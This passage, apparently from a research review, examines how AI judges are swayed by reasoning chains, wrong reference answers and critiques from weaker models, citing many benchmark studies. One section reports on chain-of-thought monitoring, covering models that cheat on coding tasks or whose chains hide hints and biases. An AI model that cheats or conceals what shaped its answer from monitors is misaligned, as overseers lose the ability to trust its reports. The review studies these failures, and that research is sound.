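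A likely reason is that weak models often reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50 to 69 percent of the right answers had reasoning that fell below the study's threshold for soundness. The average was highest on HotpotQA, at 67.9 percent. These shares depend on the threshold, and Qwen3-8B was not among the three models. But if its reasoning is similar, a strong judge will find real flaws behind many right answers, and it will be mistaken whenever it takes a flaw to mean that the answer is wrong.

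An error in a chain of reasoning often doesn't mean the answer is wrong, because many errors never affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps in reasoning models' chains depended on which others. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6 percent had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0 percent fed into an answer that was still right, and only 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. An error that did feed into the answer usually made it wrong, so a judge needs to work out whether the answer depends on the error, which is harder than spotting the error.

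Judges may also reject steps that contain no error. *TrigReason* (2026) had a large reasoning model check steps on 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The large model rejected 56.8 percent of a small model's steps and 53.4 percent of its own. The paper concludes that the large model was judging style or strategy more than validity. The nearly equal rates suggest that a rejected step is weak evidence of a mistake, though they don't prove the paper's conclusion.

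Flawed reasoning probably doesn't fully explain Claude's false rejections. A judge can say "uncertain" without thinking the answer is wrong. If a chain mentions that some sources give a different date, a careful judge has a reason to withhold "certain" even when the answer is right. Tu and colleagues did not check how many of the rejected right answers had flawed chains, so their results can't show whether Claude rejected them because the reasoning was bad or because the chain made it less sure.

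### Chains from a stronger model

Chains from DeepSeek-V3.1 had a different effect, lowering every judge's accuracy on Natural Questions by 25 to 36 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4 percent of its answers right, twice the share for Qwen3-8B. Without the chains, the six judges assessed 75.8 to 90.0 percent of these answers correctly. With them, five of the six accepted more than 90 percent of all the answers. GPT-4o accepted 17 percent of the wrong answers without the chains and 87 percent with them.

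Claude again resisted most, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 12 to 63 percent. The share of right answers it rejected also rose, from 8 to 22 percent, so the chains made it worse at telling right from wrong as well as more lenient. On GSM8K, all six judges also accepted more of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers with the chains, although there were only 22 of these. GPT-4o went from accepting 5 to accepting 16, and Claude from 3 to 6.

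Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains are plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this. The change from the Qwen3 generators is abrupt. Chains from Qwen3-32B barely affected how many wrong answers Claude accepted and raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate only from 32 to 38 percent. Because DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only generator of its strength in the study, the change could come from its ability, its writing style or the format of its chains.

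*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the generator's ability matters. The researchers had 15 models judge one another's solutions. To keep the difficulty equal, they compared wrong solutions only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Another model then labelled the errors. Weaker generators more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer. A strong generator might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving the judge few signs of the error.

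The judges in that study always saw the full solution, so it does not show how well they would have done with the answer alone. A strong model's wrong answers may be more plausible even without the reasoning. Still, both studies suggest that when the generator is much weaker than the judge, its bad reasoning is easier to catch, and the main risk is that the judge will reject right answers along with it. As the generator gets closer to the judge in ability, the larger risk is that the judge will accept wrong answers.

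### Why easy tests make acceptance look like skill

On GSM8K, where 94 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, the chains seemed to help all ten judges. With the chains, seven of them accepted at least 98.6 percent of the answers and judged 93.8 to 95.0 percent correctly, about the same as if they had accepted every answer. Without the chains, these seven judged 72.6 to 93.2 percent correctly, and their mistakes were mostly rejections of right answers.

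On MATH500, the effect of showing the judge the reasoning depended on the mix of right and wrong answers. On the full set, where 84.8 percent of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's agreement as a judge rose from 85.0 percent without the reasoning chains to 86.6 percent with them. On a balanced set that Tu and colleagues made of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, its agreement fell from 67.9 to 57.9 percent, because it accepted 59 of the wrong answers with the chains and only 37 without them.

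Five of the six judges tested on the balanced set were less accurate when shown the reasoning chains. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 52.9 to 63.6 percent. GPT-4o was by far the most accurate judge but still fell from 95.7 to 90.0 percent, with five more false acceptances and three more false rejections. Changes that small could be due to chance, but Qwen3-14B's 23.6-point drop is too large for that.

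Claude's gain on Natural Questions came from the same problem, which in this case raised its score instead of lowering it. A chain appears to improve a judge whenever it pushes the judge toward the verdict that is correct for most of the answers being judged.

### Off-topic and false sentences

Natural chains differ in many ways at once, so Tu and colleagues also edited them. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's chains on Natural Questions. One was that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They kept the answers and the rest of the chains the same.

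The table gives the percentage of answers that four of the judges accepted. In this sample, 44.8 percent of the answers were right.

| Judge | No chain | Original chain | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | False sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 |
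| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Adding true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the chain made most judges much stricter. For Qwen3-8B, this cancelled the whole effect of seeing the chain. Tu and colleagues conclude that the fluency of natural chains is a large part of what misleads judges. But the edit changed more than fluency. Four facts about oceans and bones at the start of an answer about a music video look like a malfunction, and a judge might reasonably become suspicious of everything after them.

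That suspicion led the strong judges to reject right answers, even though the inserted sentences were irrelevant to the answers. The paper does not report results separately for right and wrong answers, but the totals show the minimum share of right answers each judge rejected. GPT-4o accepted only 18.4 percent of all answers, so it must have rejected at least 59 percent of the right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98 percent of them.

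Making the sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more false sentences did not consistently lower it more. GPT-4o accepted 13.4 percent of the answers with one altered sentence, 7.8 percent in the version labelled as having three, and 23.4 percent in the version labelled as all false. The labels may partly explain this, because as printed in the paper's appendix, the "all false" version leaves the last sentence true, while the version labelled as having three errors has a false claim in every sentence.

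Position mattered more consistently. The same sentences reduced acceptance less at the end of the chain than at the start, and for Qwen3-32B, true sentences at the end raised acceptance from 85.0 to 88.8 percent. An odd sentence at the start may make a judge evaluate the rest of the chain more strictly. These tests kept both the generator's own steps and its final answer, so they don't show which of the two misleads a judge more.

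### Judges that reason first, and newer models

Tu and colleagues made their judges give a verdict at once, without working through the question, and attribute this restriction to computing costs. It probably matters a great deal, because a judge that cannot work out its own answer has little to check the chain against. Even with the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 139 of the 470 right answers that Qwen3-8B gave to GSM8K's grade-school problems. It would very probably have rejected fewer if it could have solved the problems first.

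Reasoning generally makes judges more accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off as they chose the better of two responses. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 points. It also raised the consistency of the model's verdicts from 73.9 to 83.5 percent when the researchers padded the worse response, and from 89.2 to 93.8 percent when they added an irrelevant remark about one of the assistants. But the experiment did not vary whether the judge saw a reasoning chain.

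The judges in the study by Zhou and colleagues reasoned before each verdict but still missed most of the strong generators' errors. Two judges in thinking mode, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. Reasoning first also caused some false rejections, because judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution, so some rejections of right answers come from the judge's errors rather than from the chain.

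A judge can also write out reasoning without checking much. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in reasoning chains and asked OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to assess them. When o4-mini missed an alteration, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was a valid next step. It missed alterations more often in steps full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and caught them more often in steps with fractions, square roots or other things it could calculate.

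The closest follow-up with newer models involves images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without a short explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations. Of the answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right, so a judge could gain little by accepting or rejecting all of them.

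When the judges saw the reasoning that had produced the answer, the average share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 42.4 to 28.6 percent, and the share of right answers they rejected fell from 23.3 to 11.7 percent. Overall accuracy changed by less than 2 points. Explanations written afterwards to justify the answer had almost the same effect, and deliberately persuasive ones were no worse.

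Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate leniency from a loss of judgment. Let w be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is d′ = z(w) − z(r), and its strictness is c = ½[z(w) + z(r)], where z is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. When the judges were shown the reasoning, c fell by 0.45 on average, so they became clearly more lenient. The average change in d′ was +0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to +0.31, so they did not become clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong.

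The content of the explanation mattered. Vague filler that fitted any question made judges slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter. They rejected 54.0 percent of the right answers, 30.7 percentage points more than with no explanation. The inserted sentences had a similar effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient in the main test. The explanations hardly affected Gemini, and Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though explanations made Luna more lenient on a second set of images. Most of the effect came from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average.

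Even the newer judges were working well below their abilities, because Cai and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest level each provider allowed. For example, the main test kept only questions that GPT-5.4 had solved with extended thinking, but with reasoning off it answered only 58.9 percent of them correctly. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before the verdict. But none of these studies repeats Tu and colleagues' comparison with a strong current model reasoning at full length, so it is still unknown how such a judge would respond to a weaker model's chain.

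### When the reasoning is what is being judged

So far, the judge has used the chain only as a clue to whether an answer is right. Sometimes the judge must instead determine how the model reached its answer, such as whether it cheated on a test or relied on a hint it should have ignored. The final answer may look the same either way. The chain is direct evidence of what the model did, and hiding it would remove much of what the judge needs.

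OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested whether a second model could judge a model's behavior better by reading its chain of thought, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed the first model's task, such as by adding a hint, and the second model had to detect whether the change had influenced the result. Others used mathematics problems with only a few workable methods, and the second model had to identify the one used. Others gave the first model a chance to cheat on a coding task. In almost every setting, the second model did substantially better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. In one comparison, extra reasoning time also helped it more when it had the chain of thought.

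Whether a verdict is correct therefore depends on whether the judge's task is to grade the answer or the reasoning. If a small model names the right director after confusing two films, rejecting its response is a false rejection in the first task but correct in the second. Small models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning, so a judge prompted only to decide whether a response is "good" often has to choose which of the two to grade.

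Chains are imperfect evidence even about the process. OpenAI found that chains revealed very little in one of its tests of sycophancy, where a model bends its answer to please the user. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted artificial reasoning into models' chains and found that it changed their answers, which supports treating the chain as part of the process. But when the researchers used extreme hints and asked the models to explain the change, the models failed to mention the inserted reasoning more than 90 percent of the time. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found biased answers whose chains never mentioned the bias. So a chain that describes cheating is strong evidence of it, but a clean chain is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

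## Grading against a wrong reference answer

A reference answer usually changes the judge's task from deciding whether an answer is right to deciding only whether it matches the reference. Some current prompts make this explicit. The grading prompt in *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics and astronomy problems, states that the judge's only job is to decide whether the student's final answer is equivalent to the reference, and that it is not grading the derivation.

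Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the question, and recent models do it almost perfectly when the answers are short. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 compared models' answers to exam questions with the correct answers and agreed with a simple matching program 99.31 percent of the time. A reference can therefore help a judge that could not have solved the question, at least where there is one correct answer. (On a task with many acceptable outputs, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference alone did not improve the judge's accuracy.) But a judge that only compares two answers is unlikely to notice that the reference is wrong.

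Suppose the judge compares answers with the reference perfectly, but the reference is wrong. The judge will reject every right answer, because a right answer cannot match a wrong reference. It will accept a wrong answer only if that answer repeats the reference's mistake. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong reference and s the probability that a wrong answer repeats the reference's mistake. If wrong references are equally common for right and wrong answers, the false rejection rate is e and the false acceptance rate is e × s. The false acceptance rate is usually much smaller, but s rises if the same model, or a similar one, wrote both the reference and the answer.

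Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, give an example from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answers for mathematics and reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4's reference uses the correct formula:

Area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

The three terms are 0, −3 and −3, so the area is ½ × 6 = 3. GPT-4 wrote the second term as +3, which cancelled the third and gave an area of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that looked at the points could see that this is false, because the lines from the origin to the other two points have different slopes, −1 and 1. A judge that only compares final answers would reject the correct answer of 3 and accept 0 from any model that made the same mistake.

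Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of these references by hand and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how benchmark labels stay frozen after release and pass into later benchmarks with their errors. A strong judge may therefore be grading against a much older model's mistakes, on questions the judge could easily answer itself.

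Software faults can have the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case from a system for checking contracts. A program that converted human feedback into reference labels marked a clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing from the metadata. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labeled "compliant". The model under test correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm.

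### A near-miss does more harm than an irrelevant reference

To measure the effect, Krumdick and colleagues combined the 40 MT-Bench questions with 160 new questions on business and finance. Six models answered all 200, and three analysts labelled each of the 1,200 responses for correctness. Five of the models then served as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. The judges graded either with no reference or with one of four: their own answer, a human-written answer, the human-written answer edited by people to make it wrong, or a reference from an unrelated question.

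The table shows Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement with the human labels, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The figures seem to combine results from several judges, since GPT-4o alone could not have produced the last column.

| Reference | All | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
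| From an unrelated question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

An unrelated reference made no clear difference overall, but a wrong one cut agreement by more than half. The judges could apparently ignore the unrelated reference, while the wrong one looked like a legitimate standard because its style and topic were right.

The loss came from questions the judge could answer correctly on its own, where the wrong reference lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22. On questions the judge had answered incorrectly, kappa was about the same with the wrong reference as with none. In the hand-off experiments, wrong drafts also did their damage on questions the judge could already solve.

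The errors were also the kind you would expect if the judges were matching answers to the reference. When the reference was wrong, they rarely accepted wrong answers but very often rejected right ones. They still accepted some answers that conflicted with the reference. Most of these verdicts were mistakes, but in a few cases the judge recognized that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references once people had confirmed that the answers were correct. The difference was not statistically significant.

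### When the judge writes its own reference

A judge can also answer the question first and use its answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with judges grading single responses and with judges choosing the better of a right and a wrong response. In the paired test, GPT-4o's own references raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had got wrong. The intervals around the last two figures overlap widely, so the fall could be due to chance. The other four judges also did slightly worse when they used their own wrong answers as references, which makes a real effect more likely.

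In single grading, by contrast, kappa rose slightly for four of the five judges when they used their own references on questions they had got wrong. A likely reason is that even a wrong reference helps a lenient judge reject wrong answers that contain a different mistake. In a paired test, being stricter toward both responses doesn't help the judge choose between them.

The quality of the reference could matter more than the strength of the judge. In single grading, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. In the paired test, however, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

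*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation, across 11 judges, between answering a question correctly and grading someone else's answer to it correctly, after controlling for whether that answer was right. Using the judge's own answer as the reference raised this correlation by about 0.35 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57. This rise is expected if both the strengths and the errors of the reference carry over to the verdict.

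On MMLU-Pro, self-written references improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets, and it may not apply to references from a different model.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge's own knowledge protects it from a wrong reference. The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a false one. "Random" swaps used an answer of the same type from another question, such as another person's name. "Plausible" swaps used a believable wrong answer generated by GPT-5. Thirteen judges then graded one response that gave the true answer and one that repeated the false reference.

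The study counts a verdict as correct when it follows the reference, even though the reference is false, so its accuracy scores measure how often the judge follows the reference. The table gives results for random swaps on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Judge | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 91.8 |
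| Qwen3-30B | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 98.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

When the reference was wrong, GPT-4o usually rejected both answers that matched it and answers that were true. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o rejected the answer "Bing Russell", reasoning that the reference was wrong and that the enemy is Shere Khan. It rejected true answers because they did not match the reference. It seems to have accepted an answer only if it matched both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge.

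A judge's knowledge can prevent false acceptances but do little to prevent false rejections, which helps reconcile the study with the results of Krumdick and colleagues. The protection was also weaker against believable errors. When the correct reference was swapped for a plausible wrong one, GPT-4o accepted 71.2 percent of the false answers that matched it and rejected 96.6 percent of the true ones.

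GPT-5 followed the false reference in 95.7 percent of these cases, which the study counts as being right. Measured against the truth, it was right on only about 4 percent, compared with about 41 percent for GPT-4o. The paper concludes that greater capacity does not solve the problem of judges ignoring references. In several comparisons, larger models did not follow the reference more often than smaller ones, but GPT-5 and the thinking version of the larger Qwen model followed it far more often than most of the other judges.

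Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step made it less likely to follow the reference on random swaps in three of the four datasets, because it used the extra steps to reason from its own knowledge. An explicit instruction to use only the reference helped more, reducing the accuracy lost to random swaps on Natural Questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tried references that matched the judge's own wrong answers. Judges followed these almost as reliably as the original references. A judge can detect a wrong reference only when it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge, so it will miss errors that it shares with the reference. Shared errors could easily arise when the upstream model has learned from similar data.

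### Newer judges still follow wrong references

The GPT-4o results date from 2025, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. Newer judges are much better at solving the questions, but not reliably better at grading correctly when the reference is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five newer models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The judges marked with no solution, with the correct solution, or with a false solution made by slightly changing the correct one, such as by flipping a sign or doubling a number. The table shows the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available.

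| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

The false solution hurt every judge's performance more than the correct one helped. These figures imply a break-even point, the share of false solutions at which a judge would do equally well without any solutions. It is about 4 percent for Grok, 15 percent for Gemini, 16 percent for GPT-5.2, 28 percent for DeepSeek and 30 percent for Claude. In the MT-Bench sample, 37.5 percent of the references were faulty, which is higher than all five break-even points. Natural errors may be easier or harder to resist than these artificial ones.

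When given false solutions, each judge had a rank correlation with human marks that was 0.10 to 0.20 lower than with no solution, though it remained fairly high, at 0.59 to 0.74. Yeadon and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the false solutions left the ranking of answers intact.

The experiment does not show that the judges failed to detect the errors. The prompt told them to be strict and to mark by comparison with the solution, although it also allowed credit for a correct alternative method. They had to return a mark without giving any reasoning, so a judge that detected an error in the solution had no way to report it.

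Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave still newer judges the means to check an answer. The judges had to decide whether the answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in some conditions, a line from a record of replacements. Although this record is not a reference answer, the judge can similarly consult it instead of working out the verdict.

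For 24 wrong citations, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so that the old standard appeared to be in force. From the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of the 24 errors, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17. With the faulty record, Gemini caught 1 and the other two caught 9 each. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. Given an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, GPT-5.5 used it twice and Claude never did. Some judges may therefore notice a conflict but not report it unless the reply format gives them a way to do so.

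### Obeying the reference or overruling it

Although a judge that follows the reference inherits its errors, telling judges to put their own knowledge first would be a mistake, because they would then fail to apply a correct reference when they need one. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, a human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa in single grading from 0.21 to 0.67 on the questions the model had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o would have lost that gain if it had overruled every reference it disagreed with.

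A reference can also settle what the question means. One problem used by Yeadon and colleagues asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. Without a solution to consult, all five judges accepted an answer that counted only the weight of the water. The official solution includes air pressure, which makes the force almost seven times as large. In a check of 30 verdicts, *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was right under another reading of the question.

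Designers resolve this conflict differently. Unlike the *StudyBench* prompt, the prompt in *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) tells judges to rely mainly on their own expertise and use the reference only as a guide. Neither instruction helps the judge tell which references are wrong.

The same limitation appeared when Shah and colleagues warned judges that the record was incomplete. With the warning, Gemini caught 22 of the 24 errors, up from 1, and GPT-5.5 caught 23, up from 9. But the test also included 48 older standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. Neither judge wrongly flagged any of these without the warning, but with it Gemini flagged 6 and GPT-5.5 flagged 8, the same numbers as when they had no record. The warning seems to have made them ignore the record, including its correct parts.

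When a stronger judge disagrees with a weaker model's reference answer, it should usually trust its own answer. Suppose that without the reference, the judge is right on 90 percent of questions, the reference is right on 60 percent, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, only the judge will be right on about 36, and only the reference will be right on about 6. Overlapping errors change these numbers, but the more accurate source is still more likely to be right when the two disagree. A strict matching prompt nevertheless requires the judge to follow the reference.

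A match with the reference can also deserve more trust than a mismatch. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references were too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times across 624 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete. The paper recommends trusting a match but looking for independent facts when the reference does not settle whether the answer is correct. That advice is less safe when a model wrote the reference, because an answer may match it by repeating the same mistake.

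## Critiques from weaker models

A critique contains a claimed fault and often its location and cause, and the judge can check each of these. For example, if the reported fault is that a program returns the wrong total because the loop on line 12 stops one item early, the judge can run the program on a short list, read line 12 and count the steps. A bare draft answer gives the judge much less to check, since often the only way to test an answer of "10" is to solve the problem again.

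A weak critic might help a stronger judge because checking a claimed fault may be easier than finding one. Even if many of the critic's claims are false, the judge can discard those and keep the true ones, but only if it checks them.

In early studies of model-written critiques, people read the critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two of these studies. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that critiques helped people find bugs in model-written code, although critics sometimes made up problems. Many later studies give the critique to another model, which uses it to revise an answer.

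### Weak critics that helped

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested a procedure in which a strong model answers a question, a weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises its answer after reading the critique. On 60 AIME competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 71.67 percent without a critique and 75.00 percent after revising with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 40.00 percent on its own.

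That gain is two problems out of 60, so it could be chance. The strong model also got to reconsider its answer only when it had a critique. The programming experiments of Ning, Li and Yu showed that a request to revise can by itself change a score a great deal.

To test whether the critique's content mattered, Jin and colleagues used a different pair of models, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) with critiques from Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion). For each question, they reused a single critique across all attempts. The "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one in an earlier run, and the "worst" had done the reverse, where such critiques existed. The table gives the percentage of GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions with at least one right answer among the attempts.

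| Critique | 1 attempt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 62.1 | 74.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Written for each answer | 52.0 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Best, reused | 51.5 | 66.2 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| Random, reused | 52.0 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| Worst, reused | 51.5 | 61.1 | 68.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

Random critiques helped less than critiques written for the answer at hand, and with two or four attempts they did slightly worse than no critique. The worst critiques did worse than no critique at every budget above one attempt.

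On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, even the worst critiques raised scores compared with no critique, by 6.7 points with one attempt and by about 10 with sixteen. This suggests that much of the gain came from being able to revise at all. The scores may also be noisy. As the paper describes the method, one attempt gives only one critique to choose from, so the "best" and "worst" critiques should be the same, but their scores differ by 5.5 points.

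Training can make a weak critic more useful. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to criticize its own programs, rewarding it whenever the revised program passed its tests. They then had it criticize programs by GPT-4o. The table shows GPT-4o's pass rate after five rounds of critique and revision, with the gains and losses as percentages of all problems.

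| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | With untrained critic | With trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 20.6 | 19.5 (+5.2, −6.3) | 25.5 (+7.9, −3.0) |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.3 | 35.5 (+5.4, −2.1) | 34.1 (+3.2, −1.4) |
| MBPP+ | 77.7 | 76.1 (+1.5, −3.1) | 77.9 (+0.8, −0.5) |

CodeContests is the clearest test of a weak critic, because Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 7.9 percent of its problems alone but was close to GPT-4o on the other two benchmarks. On CodeContests, the untrained critic did slight harm and the trained one clearly helped, mostly because it led GPT-4o to break about half as many working programs. A model can evidently get better at criticizing solutions while remaining weaker at solving the problems itself.

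Xie and colleagues also write that critics less capable than the model they criticize typically make results worse. Their small experiment with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder doesn't really support this. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one got worse by 9 percent, one did not change and one improved by 30 percent. Those critics also had the results of running the code, which a weak critic would not always have.

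A weak model can also help without writing the critiques. *CritICL* (2026) collects the weak model's typical failures, has another model explain them, and shows the relevant explanations to the target model before it answers.

### Weak critics that did harm

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied automated machine learning, in which a program searches for the best way to build a prediction model. For each dataset, they scored 96 candidate designs in advance, then gave a language model eight rounds to find a good one. In each round, the model read the scores so far, wrote an assessment and picked the next candidate. The search kept the best candidate it had found. They compared this with a search that picked candidates at random.

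With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random on 7 of 8 datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the worst case, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68.

The harm mostly faded with stronger critics. A 14-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.012 of random search on all six datasets used for this comparison. But larger critics were not always less harmful, since Llama-3.3-70B did worse than random search on five of the six, by up to 0.031. The harm from the 8B critic also nearly disappeared on the three datasets where Du and colleagues gave it 250 candidates and 20 rounds. They changed both numbers together, so they could not tell which one mattered.

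Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for judges. First, random search was already so good on these datasets that even perfect choices would have improved on it by less than 0.01, so the critic could hurt the results much more than it could help them. Second, a single model call wrote the critique and picked the next candidate, so there was no stronger model to reject bad advice. The result is therefore about a weak model steering a search rather than a strong model following a weak one.

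The study's error analysis is more widely useful. Du and colleagues deliberately corrupted the choices of a simple search policy that worked well. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by less than 0.005, because random choices still explore and the search always keeps the best candidate it has found. Choices that consistently pointed to poor candidates were harmful, but on the main datasets only once they made up 60 to 90 percent of rounds.

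They express this with an idealized model. In a share q of rounds the critic finds the best of m candidates, in a share β it wastes the round, and otherwise it picks at random. A good round is then worth m random picks and a wasted round is worth none. Over T rounds, the expected number of effective picks is

T(qm + 1 − q − β) = T(1 + q(m − 1) − β).

This exceeds the T picks of a random search only if q(m − 1) > β. A critic that finds the best of three candidates in 20 percent of rounds can therefore beat random search only if it wastes less than 40 percent of rounds. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Du and colleagues did not measure q, m or β for real critics.

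Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters revise their answers using critiques from either RISE-Judge or CompassJudger-2, both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. With critiques from RISE-Judge, the average score fell from 50.3 to 48.2 for one chat model and from 58.6 to 56.9 for another, and barely changed for the third. With critiques from CompassJudger-2, all three improved, by 1.0 to 3.1 points. RISE-Judge was the less accurate judge, averaging 61.6 on four judging benchmarks against 72.1 for CompassJudger-2. Since the two critics share a base model, the difference must come from their training. The paper gives no error margins for the changes.

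A critic can also be wrong because it lacks information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, systems revised their answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to conform to. Their performance on instruction following and question answering ended below where it started, and on instruction following it fell further with each round.

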